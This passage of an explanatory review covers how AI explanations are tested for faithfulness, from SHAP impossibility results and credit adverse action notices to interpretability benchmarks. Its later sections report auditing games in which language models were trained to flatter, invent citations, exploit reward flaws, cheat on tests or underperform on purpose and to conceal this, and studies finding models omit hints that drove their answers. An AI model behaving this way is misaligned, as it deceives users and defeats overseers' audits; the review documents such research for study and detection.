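| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Adds noise to the top-ranked features | The output moves, up or down | Average |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | Deletes everything except the rationale | The output stays high | One comparison |
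| Retained support | Insertion | Restores the top-ranked pixels to a blurred picture | The output is high | Average |
| Retained support | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Adds noise to the other features | The output stays where it was | Average |

Small differences in this table can matter a lot to a refused applicant. Suppose her long-standing job lowered her refusal score. An explanation that listed the job among the top features could score well on the prediction gap, because adding noise to that feature changes the output. It would score badly on comprehensiveness, because deleting the job raises her refusal score. If the explanation is meant to list what counted against her, only the low comprehensiveness score is correct.

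The scheme covers only tests that leave the model alone and vary its input. ROAR, which retrains the model, does not fit.

### One incomplete requirement, or several different ones?

Shanklin and colleagues think two faithfulness scores can disagree because the shared requirement behind them is incomplete. In their view, everyone agrees that a faithful explanation is accurate about the model, but someone must still specify what the explanation claims. They reject two other accounts of the disagreement. One is that the scores are noisy measures of the same quantity, like two imprecise thermometers. The other is that people hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do about fairness.

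Their case against the thermometer comparison is strong. Noisy instruments should converge as they improve, but the scores in the four-feature example are exact and still conflict. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure different things, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other without any error. Still, a lot of disagreement in practice does come from error. Song and colleagues improved ROAR scores by blurring saliency maps, which shows a fault in ROAR under any definition of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as what replaces a deleted feature, could be part of the specification in one setting and a source of error in another.

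The argument against rival concepts is weaker. They point out that all eight scores judge accuracy by the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. But their scheme only admits scores computed from those outputs, so a score with a different standard could not have entered the table. They mention one such standard themselves, that an explanation might be faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. Suppose two models give identical outputs for every possible applicant, but one calculates a postcode penalty and cancels it at a later step. Every score in the table would be the same for both models, though a researcher who studies the internal workings of networks might distinguish between them. The table therefore supports the claim only for scores based on inputs and outputs, and they limit their conclusion to that kind of evaluation.

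They have another argument that doesn't depend on the table. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a highlighted passage doesn't make one. If the bank highlights its own record of the missed payments, the highlight could mean that the refusal depended on that record, which is false because the agency's copy would have had the same effect. It could also mean that the record was enough to produce most of the refusal score, which is true. An attribution of 0.3 is just as ambiguous, since it could be a prediction of what happens if the fact is removed or only a place in a ranking. In 2021, Jacovi and Goldberg had called the requirement that explanations be accurate "vague and incomplete", and proposed that the causal story people read into an explanation should be true of the system.

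This argument seems right, but it is open to abuse. If an explanation has no fixed claim, a vendor can score its product first and decide on the claim afterwards. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want whoever chooses a score to justify each choice by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

### What a SHAP value leaves undetermined

Many people read an attribution as a claim about what would happen if a feature changed a little. An applicant who learns that her income "contributed 30 points" to a refusal will probably conclude that a slightly higher income would have helped. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for a large class of models she cannot infer this from SHAP or integrated gradients.

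The proof uses two properties that both methods have. An attribution method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over some reference inputs, called the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the attribution for feature $j$, $f$ is the model and $\mu$ is the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Both properties sound desirable, and people often recommend SHAP because it has them.

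To see the problem, suppose the bank refuses anyone with a score above 55, and the baseline is a single reference applicant who earns £50,000. Three possible models treat income differently:

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| £35,000 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| £50,000 (the reference) | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If income is the only feature, its attribution must be 60 − 30 = 30 under all three models, by completeness. If the models also add or subtract points separately for other details, the attribution is still 30, by linearity. Yet with another £5,000 a year, the applicant would get the loan under A, see no change under B and move further from approval under C. Conversely, if the score at £50,000 were 60 instead of 30, her income would get an attribution of zero under every model, even though a small change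 in it would still move her score under A and C. A gradient would distinguish the three models because it measures the slope at £30,000.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved the general version: for any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. They then imagined a user who looks at the attribution and chooses between two answers, such as "more income lowers the score" and "more income raises it". Let specificity be her lowest chance of choosing the first answer among all models for which it is correct, and sensitivity her lowest chance of choosing the second among all models for which that is correct. With a complete and linear method,

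$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

however she uses the numbers. Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, and so does exactly as well as the limit allows.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value, that the baseline includes something outside the range she is asking about, and that the set of possible models includes functions made from a few straight pieces, like those in the table. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the last condition. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply and the attributions give her the right answer. A bank can also rule out some models during training. If it forces the refusal score never to rise with income, it eliminates model C, but A and B are still indistinguishable.

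"No better than guessing" therefore describes the worst case over all the models that the user cannot rule out, so it does not prove that SHAP performs at chance on the models that banks actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP and other attribution methods on neural networks trained on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions could be used to predict the direction in which the output moved or to identify the features to which it was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some, but not all, of the tabular tasks.

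On images, no method did much better than guessing. The results on tables are more worrying, though, because each image question concerned a single pixel, and few people use a saliency map to find out about one pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which researchers drew the inference that the theorem undermines, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's survival results.

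### Asking the model the question directly

Someone who can run the model can find out what an extra £5,000 would do by typing in £35,000. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs it takes to answer a slightly harder question, whether any change within a range would make a difference. The tester picks $n$ random values in the range and reports that the feature matters if any of them moves the output. This never produces a false alarm, and the chance of catching a feature that matters is

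$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\delta$ is the width of the range, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in the output that the tester cares about, and $L$ is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With a 5% range, a 1% change in output and $L = 1$, five runs give a better than 90% chance for a single feature. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may move together, and for ten it is about 20,000 runs. That is still cheap for a loan model. The guarantee does need the limit on steepness, and many credit models are built from decision trees, whose output moves in jumps.

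Asking directly works only for people who know what to ask and have access to the model, and a refused applicant usually has neither. She needs the lender to pick out a few facts from perhaps hundreds, many of which overlap. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Suppose the bank trains its model twice and gets two equally accurate versions, one relying on the bank's own record of missed payments and the other on the agency's. A faithful ranking would put a different record first for each version. To get the same ranking from both, the bank must misdescribe one version or leave the two records unranked.

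*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to whole groups can succeed in such cases.

### The reasons an American lender must give

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal in an adverse action notice. The duty also covers some unfavourable changes to existing credit. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. These rules come close to requiring faithfulness by law.

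The rule requires little else. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, the notice must name a specific feature but need not state how or why that feature counted against the applicant. The regulators discourage listing more than four reasons. They don't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but their official commentary gives two examples. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

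According to a 1976 Senate report, creditors who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Congress also meant the notices to educate applicants and help them correct mistakes in their records. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, reminded lenders that the duty applies to complex algorithms and that they must check the accuracy of any method they use to explain those algorithms, but it did not specify how. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025 along with much other guidance, but according to Shanklin and colleagues the statute and the commentary on accurate reasons still apply.

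### The Wells Fargo procedure

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposes a way to choose the reasons for a refusal. The bank later filed a patent application for the method, which compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would accept. Like SHAP, it averages each detail's effect on the model's score over all possible orders of changing the details, but it is quicker to compute because it uses one reference applicant instead of many. The details with the largest averages become the reasons.

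Nair and colleagues demonstrated it on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features and a model that predicts default. They refused anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeded 25%. One refused applicant had an 85.8% chance. Her four largest contributions were the number of accounts with late payments in the past year (31%), the amount past due (29%), the age of her oldest credit product (27%) and another count of late accounts (17%), so three of four reasons would have told her nearly the same thing. When the researchers grouped correlated features and treated each group as one factor, late payments accounted for 76% and the age of her credit for 30%. (Balances had a small negative contribution, which is why these exceed 100%.)

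*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a group's Shapley value need not equal the sum of its members' values, so a lender can't run ordinary SHAP and total the results. Here, the three late-payment features contributed 76.8% separately but 75.7% as a group, and the share for credit age rose by almost four points although it wasn't grouped with anything. The paper also notes a drawback of grouping. If the revolving-credit group counts against an applicant, the lender still doesn't know whether to name a high balance, a low limit or the resulting high utilisation (the share of her credit limit that she has used).

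### Which of its choices the setting justifies

Shanklin and colleagues proved that the Wells Fargo procedure always picks the notice that does best on a variant of faithfulness correlation. The tester in this variant changes random groups of factors to the reference applicant's values, and a notice does well if the score falls most when the group includes many of the factors the notice names. The procedure therefore implicitly tests faithfulness, and they could examine the choices built into that test one by one.

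They first examined the reference applicant. A notice has to explain why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving her, so they argue for a reference close to the pass mark. The demonstration used a much stronger one, a profile set at the 75th percentile of each feature, with a default risk of 1.6%. The effect is clearest for the other refused applicant in the demonstration, whose risk of 29.4% put her just over the limit. On the model's log-odds scale, she is 3.24 units from the reference but only 0.22 from approval, so the procedure explains a gap about fifteen times as large as the one that kept her from getting the card. Her recent credit inquiries contributed 1.01 units, so fewer inquiries alone would probably have been enough, but she could not learn this from a notice that only listed her largest contributions.

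Shanklin and colleagues find support for a nearby reference in the regulators' first example, the average of applicants who only just passed. The second example, the average of all applicants, supports it much less, because that average may be far from the pass mark. The argument for a nearby reference therefore depends mainly on the purpose of helping applicants see where they fell short. Nair and colleagues list the nearest point on the boundary among their options, but warn that the boundary is itself an estimate and that a different reference for every applicant could be hard to explain to customers.

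It is less clear how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high utilisation. Together these add 4 units to her log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Her late payments add 3 units and her credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of her other factors.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if she corrects only this |
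|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the credit agency had made a mistake in the applicant's utilisation figure, the notice would not prompt her to check it, although correcting it would help her more than correcting either of the factors named.

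Ranking factors by the last column instead does not solve the problem. Credit history and utilisation would come first, but correcting both lowers her log-odds by only 4, because correcting either one removes the whole joint effect. Correcting the two factors in the Shapley notice lowers them by 5.5. The best pair is late payments with either credit history or utilisation, which lowers them by 7, and neither ranking selects it. Shanklin and colleagues also give the opposite case, in which a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, as with the bank's duplicate records of missed payments. Correcting one record leaves the penalty in place, so a ranking by single corrections scores both records at zero and obscures the main reason for the refusal.

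The regulation doesn't settle which ranking is right, because it never defines "principal" in terms of joint effects. A lender has a reason to use Shapley values if it wants to divide responsibility for the gap, but a reason to avoid them if it wants to help applicants find errors. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open, along with the procedure's grading rule and its use of correlation.

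### Tests of the tools that lenders can buy

A lender that only needs to know which explanation tools are clearly bad can compare them without settling all this. FinRegLab, an American non-profit that studies financial technology, ran such a comparison with researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), the team gave seven companies the same credit models and asked each to identify what drove the models' decisions. The team also included its own versions of open-source methods such as LIME and SHAP. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features, and the team trained them on real credit records of American consumers from 2009 to 2017.

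They had no list of true reasons to check against, so they used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants who resembled the refused applicant on the features a tool had named, and checked whether the model tended to refuse them too. In the second, they changed the named features in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. For comparison, they made similar changes to randomly chosen features and to features closely correlated with the named ones. Including the correlated features makes the baseline demanding, since a tool could beat random choice just by naming features correlated with the ones that matter to the model.

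Some tools passed both tests, but others did no better than correlated features, or even random ones. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for the more complex models, and no tool was best at every task. The good tools mostly agreed. When they disagreed about a complex model, it was often because one had identified 30-day mortgage delinquencies and another 60-day ones. Most of these disagreements disappeared when the researchers grouped related features.

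These results are for products on sale in 2023, and the report doesn't identify which company had which results, so a lender cannot use it to choose a supplier. The tests also don't cover the notice itself. Lenders translate the features that drove a decision into standard phrases, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and Blattner and colleagues could not test that step because their data supplier had masked the names of some features. They ask how much information remains when a lender reduces hundreds or thousands of features to four phrases, and even a perfect score on both tests would not show this.

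The same project found that a good explanation of a model may not help make it fairer. Lenders also have to look for less discriminatory versions of their models, and a traditional approach is to drop the few features that contribute most to the disparity between groups. Some tools identified features that accounted for much of the disparity. But when Blattner and colleagues followed the companies' recommendations and dropped a few of these features, the models became much less accurate and not significantly fairer. Automated searches that built fairness into the model's training did better.

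## Tests on models whose inner workings are known in advance

The FinRegLab team had no list of true reasons to check explanations against. In a known-answer test, researchers solve this problem by building or training a model so that they know the correct explanation in advance. They then check whether an explanation method finds it. The hard part is making sure that the model works as they intended.

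### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Suppose the bank stamps a small logo on the old application of every customer who later defaulted, then trains a model on all the old applications. The model may learn to use the logo. But it may instead rely on income and missed payments, which also predict default, and an explanation that leaves out the logo would then be correct.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed this ambiguity by scrambling the labels first. In the bank's case, the tester would toss a coin for each old application, label it "defaulted" if the coin came up heads, and stamp only the applications with that label. Nothing else in the file now predicts the label, so a model that gets 95% of new files right must be using the logo. The tester can also scramble less thoroughly, keeping each original label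 with probability $r$ and reversing it otherwise. A model that ignores the logo can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$\max(r, 1-r)$$

and anything well above that must come from the logo.

Earlier tests lacked this guarantee. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared models whose reliance on certain features was supposed to differ in a known way. When the task was to name the background of a picture, a correct explanation was supposed to mark an object that went with the background. Zhou and colleagues objected that a model could do this task from the background alone. They also trained a model on another team's pictures of dogs and birds, in which the background was supposed to be the correct explanation, and found that the model did well when given only the animals.

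Their own main experiment used photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse. They assigned the labels at random and altered part of each picture in one class by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. They trained 100 networks, and 70 of them classified more than 95% of the test pictures correctly. For those 70, nearly all the attribution should fall on the altered region, but none of the five methods tested came consistently close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution on altered regions that covered 40% of the picture. A random map would have put 40% there.

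The maps showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can identify the unmarked class by the lack of a watermark in the usual place, and the correct explanation then includes that empty place. LIME can cover a watermark to see what changes, but it can hardly add a missing one. SHAP also did better with larger watermarks, although people need the most help with faint ones.

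When the labels are only partly scrambled, the bird deserves some of the credit. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to show that, if the network is nearly always right, the altered region should get at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit, which is at least 80% when $r = 0.7$. As $r$ rose, SHAP's attributions to that region fell as expected when the alteration was a watermark, but not for the other alterations. I would give this result less weight than the others because the bound divides up the network's accuracy, whereas SHAP divides up a single output.

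Attention did badly on text. Zhou and colleagues labelled beer reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Because the labels were random, the classifier could only have reached its accuracy of over 97% by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention in the first training run and 10.3% on average over 11 runs.

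Rationale models select some of the words in a text and pass only those to a classifier. Nearly all of them picked out the articles ("a" and "the") almost perfectly. In a harder version of the test, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and the articles in the other half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". Some rationales then included uninformative articles and left out informative ones, so a reader would have mistaken useless words for reasons behind the classification.

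Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before applying it to a real model, by training a model that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. A bank could do this cheaply with its own old files.

### When nobody knows what to look for

A tester who planted a logo knows to look for it, but an auditor usually doesn't know what might be wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), some of whom also worked on the randomisation checks, took up this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training pictures of one class. They then checked directly whether a network relied on the shortcut, rather than scrambling the labels. They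 counted a network as defective if adding the shortcut to pictures from other classes switched its answer to the class it was planted in more than 85% of the time, and as normal if every shortcut did so less than 10% of the time.

When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the defective network's saliency maps highlighted it fairly well. Their similarity to the ideal map was between 0.65 and 0.81, on a scale where identical images score 1 and random ones score close to 0. But maps for the normal network, which ignored the tag, also resembled that ideal map (0.46 to 0.61). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not safely conclude that the network used it. With the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even for someone who knew about the blur.

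An auditor who has only untagged X-rays would have to notice something odd about the maps. For three of the four methods, the defective network's maps of these X-rays differed from the normal network's, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. But the auditor has no normal network to compare with, and a difference alone would not point her to a hospital tag.

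Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The median answers were:

| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, warning |
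|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that only TCAV led people to reject the defective model conclusively, and only when they had been warned. TCAV measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes, so it is well suited to confirming a suspicion but not to forming one.

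The results in the table are slightly more favorable to the explanations than the paper's conclusion is. Without a warning, SmoothGrad maps and TCAV each lowered the median rating for the defective model by a point, to 3, and left it unchanged for the normal one, which is a transparency gain of a sort. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital might well go ahead with a model rated that way. The influential training pictures lowered the median for both models, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

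*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) countered that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts, and proposed a score for comparing all types of explanation in that setting.

### Networks that follow a known program

When researchers plant a shortcut, they know which part of the input matters, but not what happens inside the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often make claims about what happens inside, for example that a particular set of components and connections, called a circuit, carries out a task. To check such a claim, they need a network whose circuit they already know.

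One way to get a model with known inner workings is to write a short program and translate it into a network's weights. Tracr does this for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The resulting network follows the program by construction, but most of its weights are zero, and a method that works on it may fail on a network trained in the usual way. *AttributionLab* (2023) tests feature attributions in a fully synthetic setting. It acknowledges that such settings may look primitive, but describes them as a controlled laboratory for examining a method before anyone relies on it.

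Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) sought a compromise in *InterpBench* by training fairly ordinary networks to follow known programs. Suppose a program counts an applicant's missed payments, then turns the count and her income into a score. The trainer runs the program and the network on an applicant with two missed payments, but overwrites the count in both with its value for someone who missed five. The program then returns the score she would get with five missed payments, and the training penalises the network if it returns anything else. Another part of the network could still count payments and influence the score, so the trainer also overwrites the parts that have no counterpart in the program and penalises any change in the output.

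InterpBench contains 86 such networks, and Gupta and colleagues tried five methods of finding circuits on 16 of them. They knew which connections belonged to each circuit, so they scored each method by how often it ranked a true connection above a false one. A method called ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the network it can switch off. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from a method that needs much less computation, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients at several points.

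This ranking should be treated with caution. Gradients in the InterpBench networks were unusually small, possibly because training continued until the networks matched their programs perfectly. That would handicap some gradient-based methods in a way that may not apply to ordinary networks. The networks' true circuits may also not be fully known, because when Gupta and colleagues set components to zero, some outside the supposed circuit affected the output, although many researchers consider that kind of test unreliable. The networks are also tiny, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails even here will not be faithful on a large language model. That seems reasonable for most failures, but success here is much weaker evidence that a method will be faithful on a large model.

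### Checking circuits in ordinary language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared methods on a network with a known circuit and on four ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary. Nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary models, so the benchmark uses a perturbation test inside the network. The tester replaces the activity of everything outside the proposed circuit with its values for a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the original behaviour survives:

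$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right answer over the contrasting prompt's answer, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full network, and $\emptyset$ is the network with everything replaced. If the circuit accounts for all the behaviour, $f$ is 1. One of the benchmark's two scores is the average distance of $f$ from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so a lower score is better.

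Lower scores are better, and random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The best method overall, which is related to integrated gradients, scored between 0.00 and 0.22 depending on the model and task, so these methods find parts of the network that matter.

One method scored nearly perfectly on the perturbation test but did worse than chance on the known-answer test. It replaces each connection in turn and records the effect, which is slow but exact. On the sentence task in GPT-2, an early language model, its score of 0.02 was the best of any method. On the network with the known circuit, which does the same kind of task, it ranked true connections above false ones only 28% of the time. Random guessing should give about 50%, and the benchmark's random circuits scored 44%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave the method too few examples because it is so slow, and that the effects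 of single connections may not predict the effects of several together.

The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular step of a calculation inside a model. For example, adding 17 and 25 by hand involves carrying a one. If a language model does the same, replacing its carry with the zero carry from 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. At the best location in Llama 3.1, the best method produced the predicted answer 65% of the time, and in Gemma 2 every method performed at chance. But Mueller and colleagues point out that these models may not carry. The researchers proposed the algorithm themselves, so a failure may mean either that the method is bad or that the models don't add this way.

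### Simple baselines

Methods did better on multiple-choice science questions, where the step to find was the position of the right answer in the list. Sparse autoencoders were disappointing, though. Mueller and colleagues let a selection procedure choose either from an autoencoder's patterns or from the network's raw neurons. Averaged over locations, 63% of the swaps in Gemma 2 and 69% in Llama 3.1 had the predicted effect with the neurons, compared with 54% and 55% with the patterns. A method that used the hypothesis to learn its own features reached 76% and 74%. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a later contest on the same benchmark, in which entries that learned more flexible, non-linear features improved substantially on the original methods for this kind of task, and combining several methods helped with circuits.

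*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the labels given to an autoencoder's patterns. If "baseball" is the right label for a pattern, strengthening that pattern should make the model write about baseball. The study used 500 labelled concepts for each of four locations in two Gemma 2 models. Another language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on how well they included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. Simply asking the model to include the concept worked best, and further training came second. Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means, a very simple method that averages the model's internal activity over texts with the concept and subtracts the average over texts without it. They were also worse than difference-in-means at detecting whether a text contained the concept.

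The success of prompting is little evidence about transparency, because asking a model to mention baseball doesn't explain how it does so. The comparison with difference-in-means is more informative, because that method also finds something inside the network, and it needed only 144 labelled examples per concept. But difference-in-means requires someone to name the concept first, whereas sparse autoencoders are appealing because they might find concepts nobody thought to look for.

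Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal, that AxBench underestimated the autoencoders. They relabelled the patterns by matching them to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength separately for each pattern. The autoencoders then scored close to a standard form of further training on AxBench's scale, but still below prompting. This is good evidence that some patterns control what their labels name. It is a less direct answer to AxBench, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, and steering with those is easier than steering towards a concept somebody else has picked. Labelling with hand-tagged data also gives up part of the advantage of not needing to know the concepts beforehand.

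In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some of the values normally set by training were held random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how interpretable their patterns were, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing the model's behaviour. The language model itself was intact, unlike in Heap and colleagues' experiment. The trained autoencoders may still have learned something real, but Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to establish this.

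### Searching for a hidden behaviour

All these scores are for the tool alone, but measuring the transparency gain also requires an investigator. In an auditing game, researchers train a language model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. In another game that year, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that were underperforming on purpose. The first game's four teams and one model are too few to rank tools, and auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer.

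Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They trained each version of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from fictional documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version, by a milder or a stronger method, not to admit the behaviour when asked, which produced 56 models in total. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

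| What the agent could use | Success rate | Gain over chat alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% | – |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Chat and automated user sampling | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| Chat and summaries of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Chat and "honesty" steering | 22.3% | −13.2 |

The three most successful tools have the model continue a raw text, write the user's next message, or carry on from an opening the agent chose, using many varied prompts from a helper model. None of these tools explains anything. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than chat alone.

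The five tools that look inside the model had mixed results. They included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against admission, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues had refined their tools on 12 models, all with the milder training, which may explain part of the difference. Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit on any type of model, although they helped in particular cases. One model expressed scepticism of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 of 16 with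 the autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle.

The agent failed to use good evidence from some tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found patterns related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A tester who scored only the tool's output would have counted this as a success. A better auditor might have made the connection, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between the evidence tools produce and the evidence agents use to narrow as agents improve.

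The gains might also differ for a behaviour that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that arose gradually throughout training could be more spread out and harder for the same tools to find.

The agent also knew there was something to find, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty as long as the tenth was right. An auditor of a real model has to consider that nothing may be wrong, and a false accusation could have serious consequences. "Honesty" steering often made models report faults they did not have, which misled the agent. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often an auditor with these tools would accuse a model without faults.

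## Do language models' own explanations report what drove the answer?

The simplest way to find out why a language model refused an applicant is to ask it, or to read the chain of thought (CoT) it wrote before deciding. Neither requires access to the network's weights, and both produce plain English. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset also treated it as a way to make the model interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

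A language model's explanation of its own answer is nearly always plausible, because the model learned to write from people who give sensible-sounding reasons. To check whether the explanation is faithful, researchers need cases in which they know what drove the answer, and they usually create these by introducing the cause themselves.

### The hint experiment

Suppose the bank's language model can approve an application, refuse it, ask for more documents or offer a smaller loan. A tester gives it 100 applications and records its decisions. For each application, she then picks one of the three decisions the model did not make, adds a line suggesting it, such as "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one", and runs the model again. If the model switches to the suggested decision, the added line probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the model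 switches this way 40 times and its explanation mentions the manager in 10 of those cases, the mention rate is 25%.

Some of the 40 switches would have happened anyway, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. An explanation of one of those switches is right to leave the manager out. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), corrected for this by assuming that random switches fall evenly on all the options. Suppose another 16 applications switched to one of the two decisions that were neither the original nor the suggested one, eight to each. Then about eight of the 40 switches were probably chance as well, and the manager's line caused the other 32. If $s$ is the number of switches to the suggested answer, $m$ the number of those with a mention, and $c$ the number expected by chance,

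$$\text{corrected rate} = \min\left(\frac{m/s}{1 - c/s},\ 1\right)$$

which here is 0.25/0.8, or 31%.

When questions have right answers, random switches don't fall evenly across the other options. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 difficult science questions twice, without hints (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025). The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and answered 16 of those (31%) correctly the second time. Suppose the tester's 100 cases had been exam questions that the model first got wrong, and every hint had pointed to the right answer. At METR's rate, about 31 of the 40 switches would have happened without a hint. The remaining nine switches are fewer than the ten mentions, so the corrected rate would be at its cap of 100%.

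A mention rate therefore means little until the tester knows how often the model gives the suggested answer without the hint. The tester can measure this by running each question several times with and without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) calculates a correction of this kind separately for each question.

### Mention rates from 2023 to 2026

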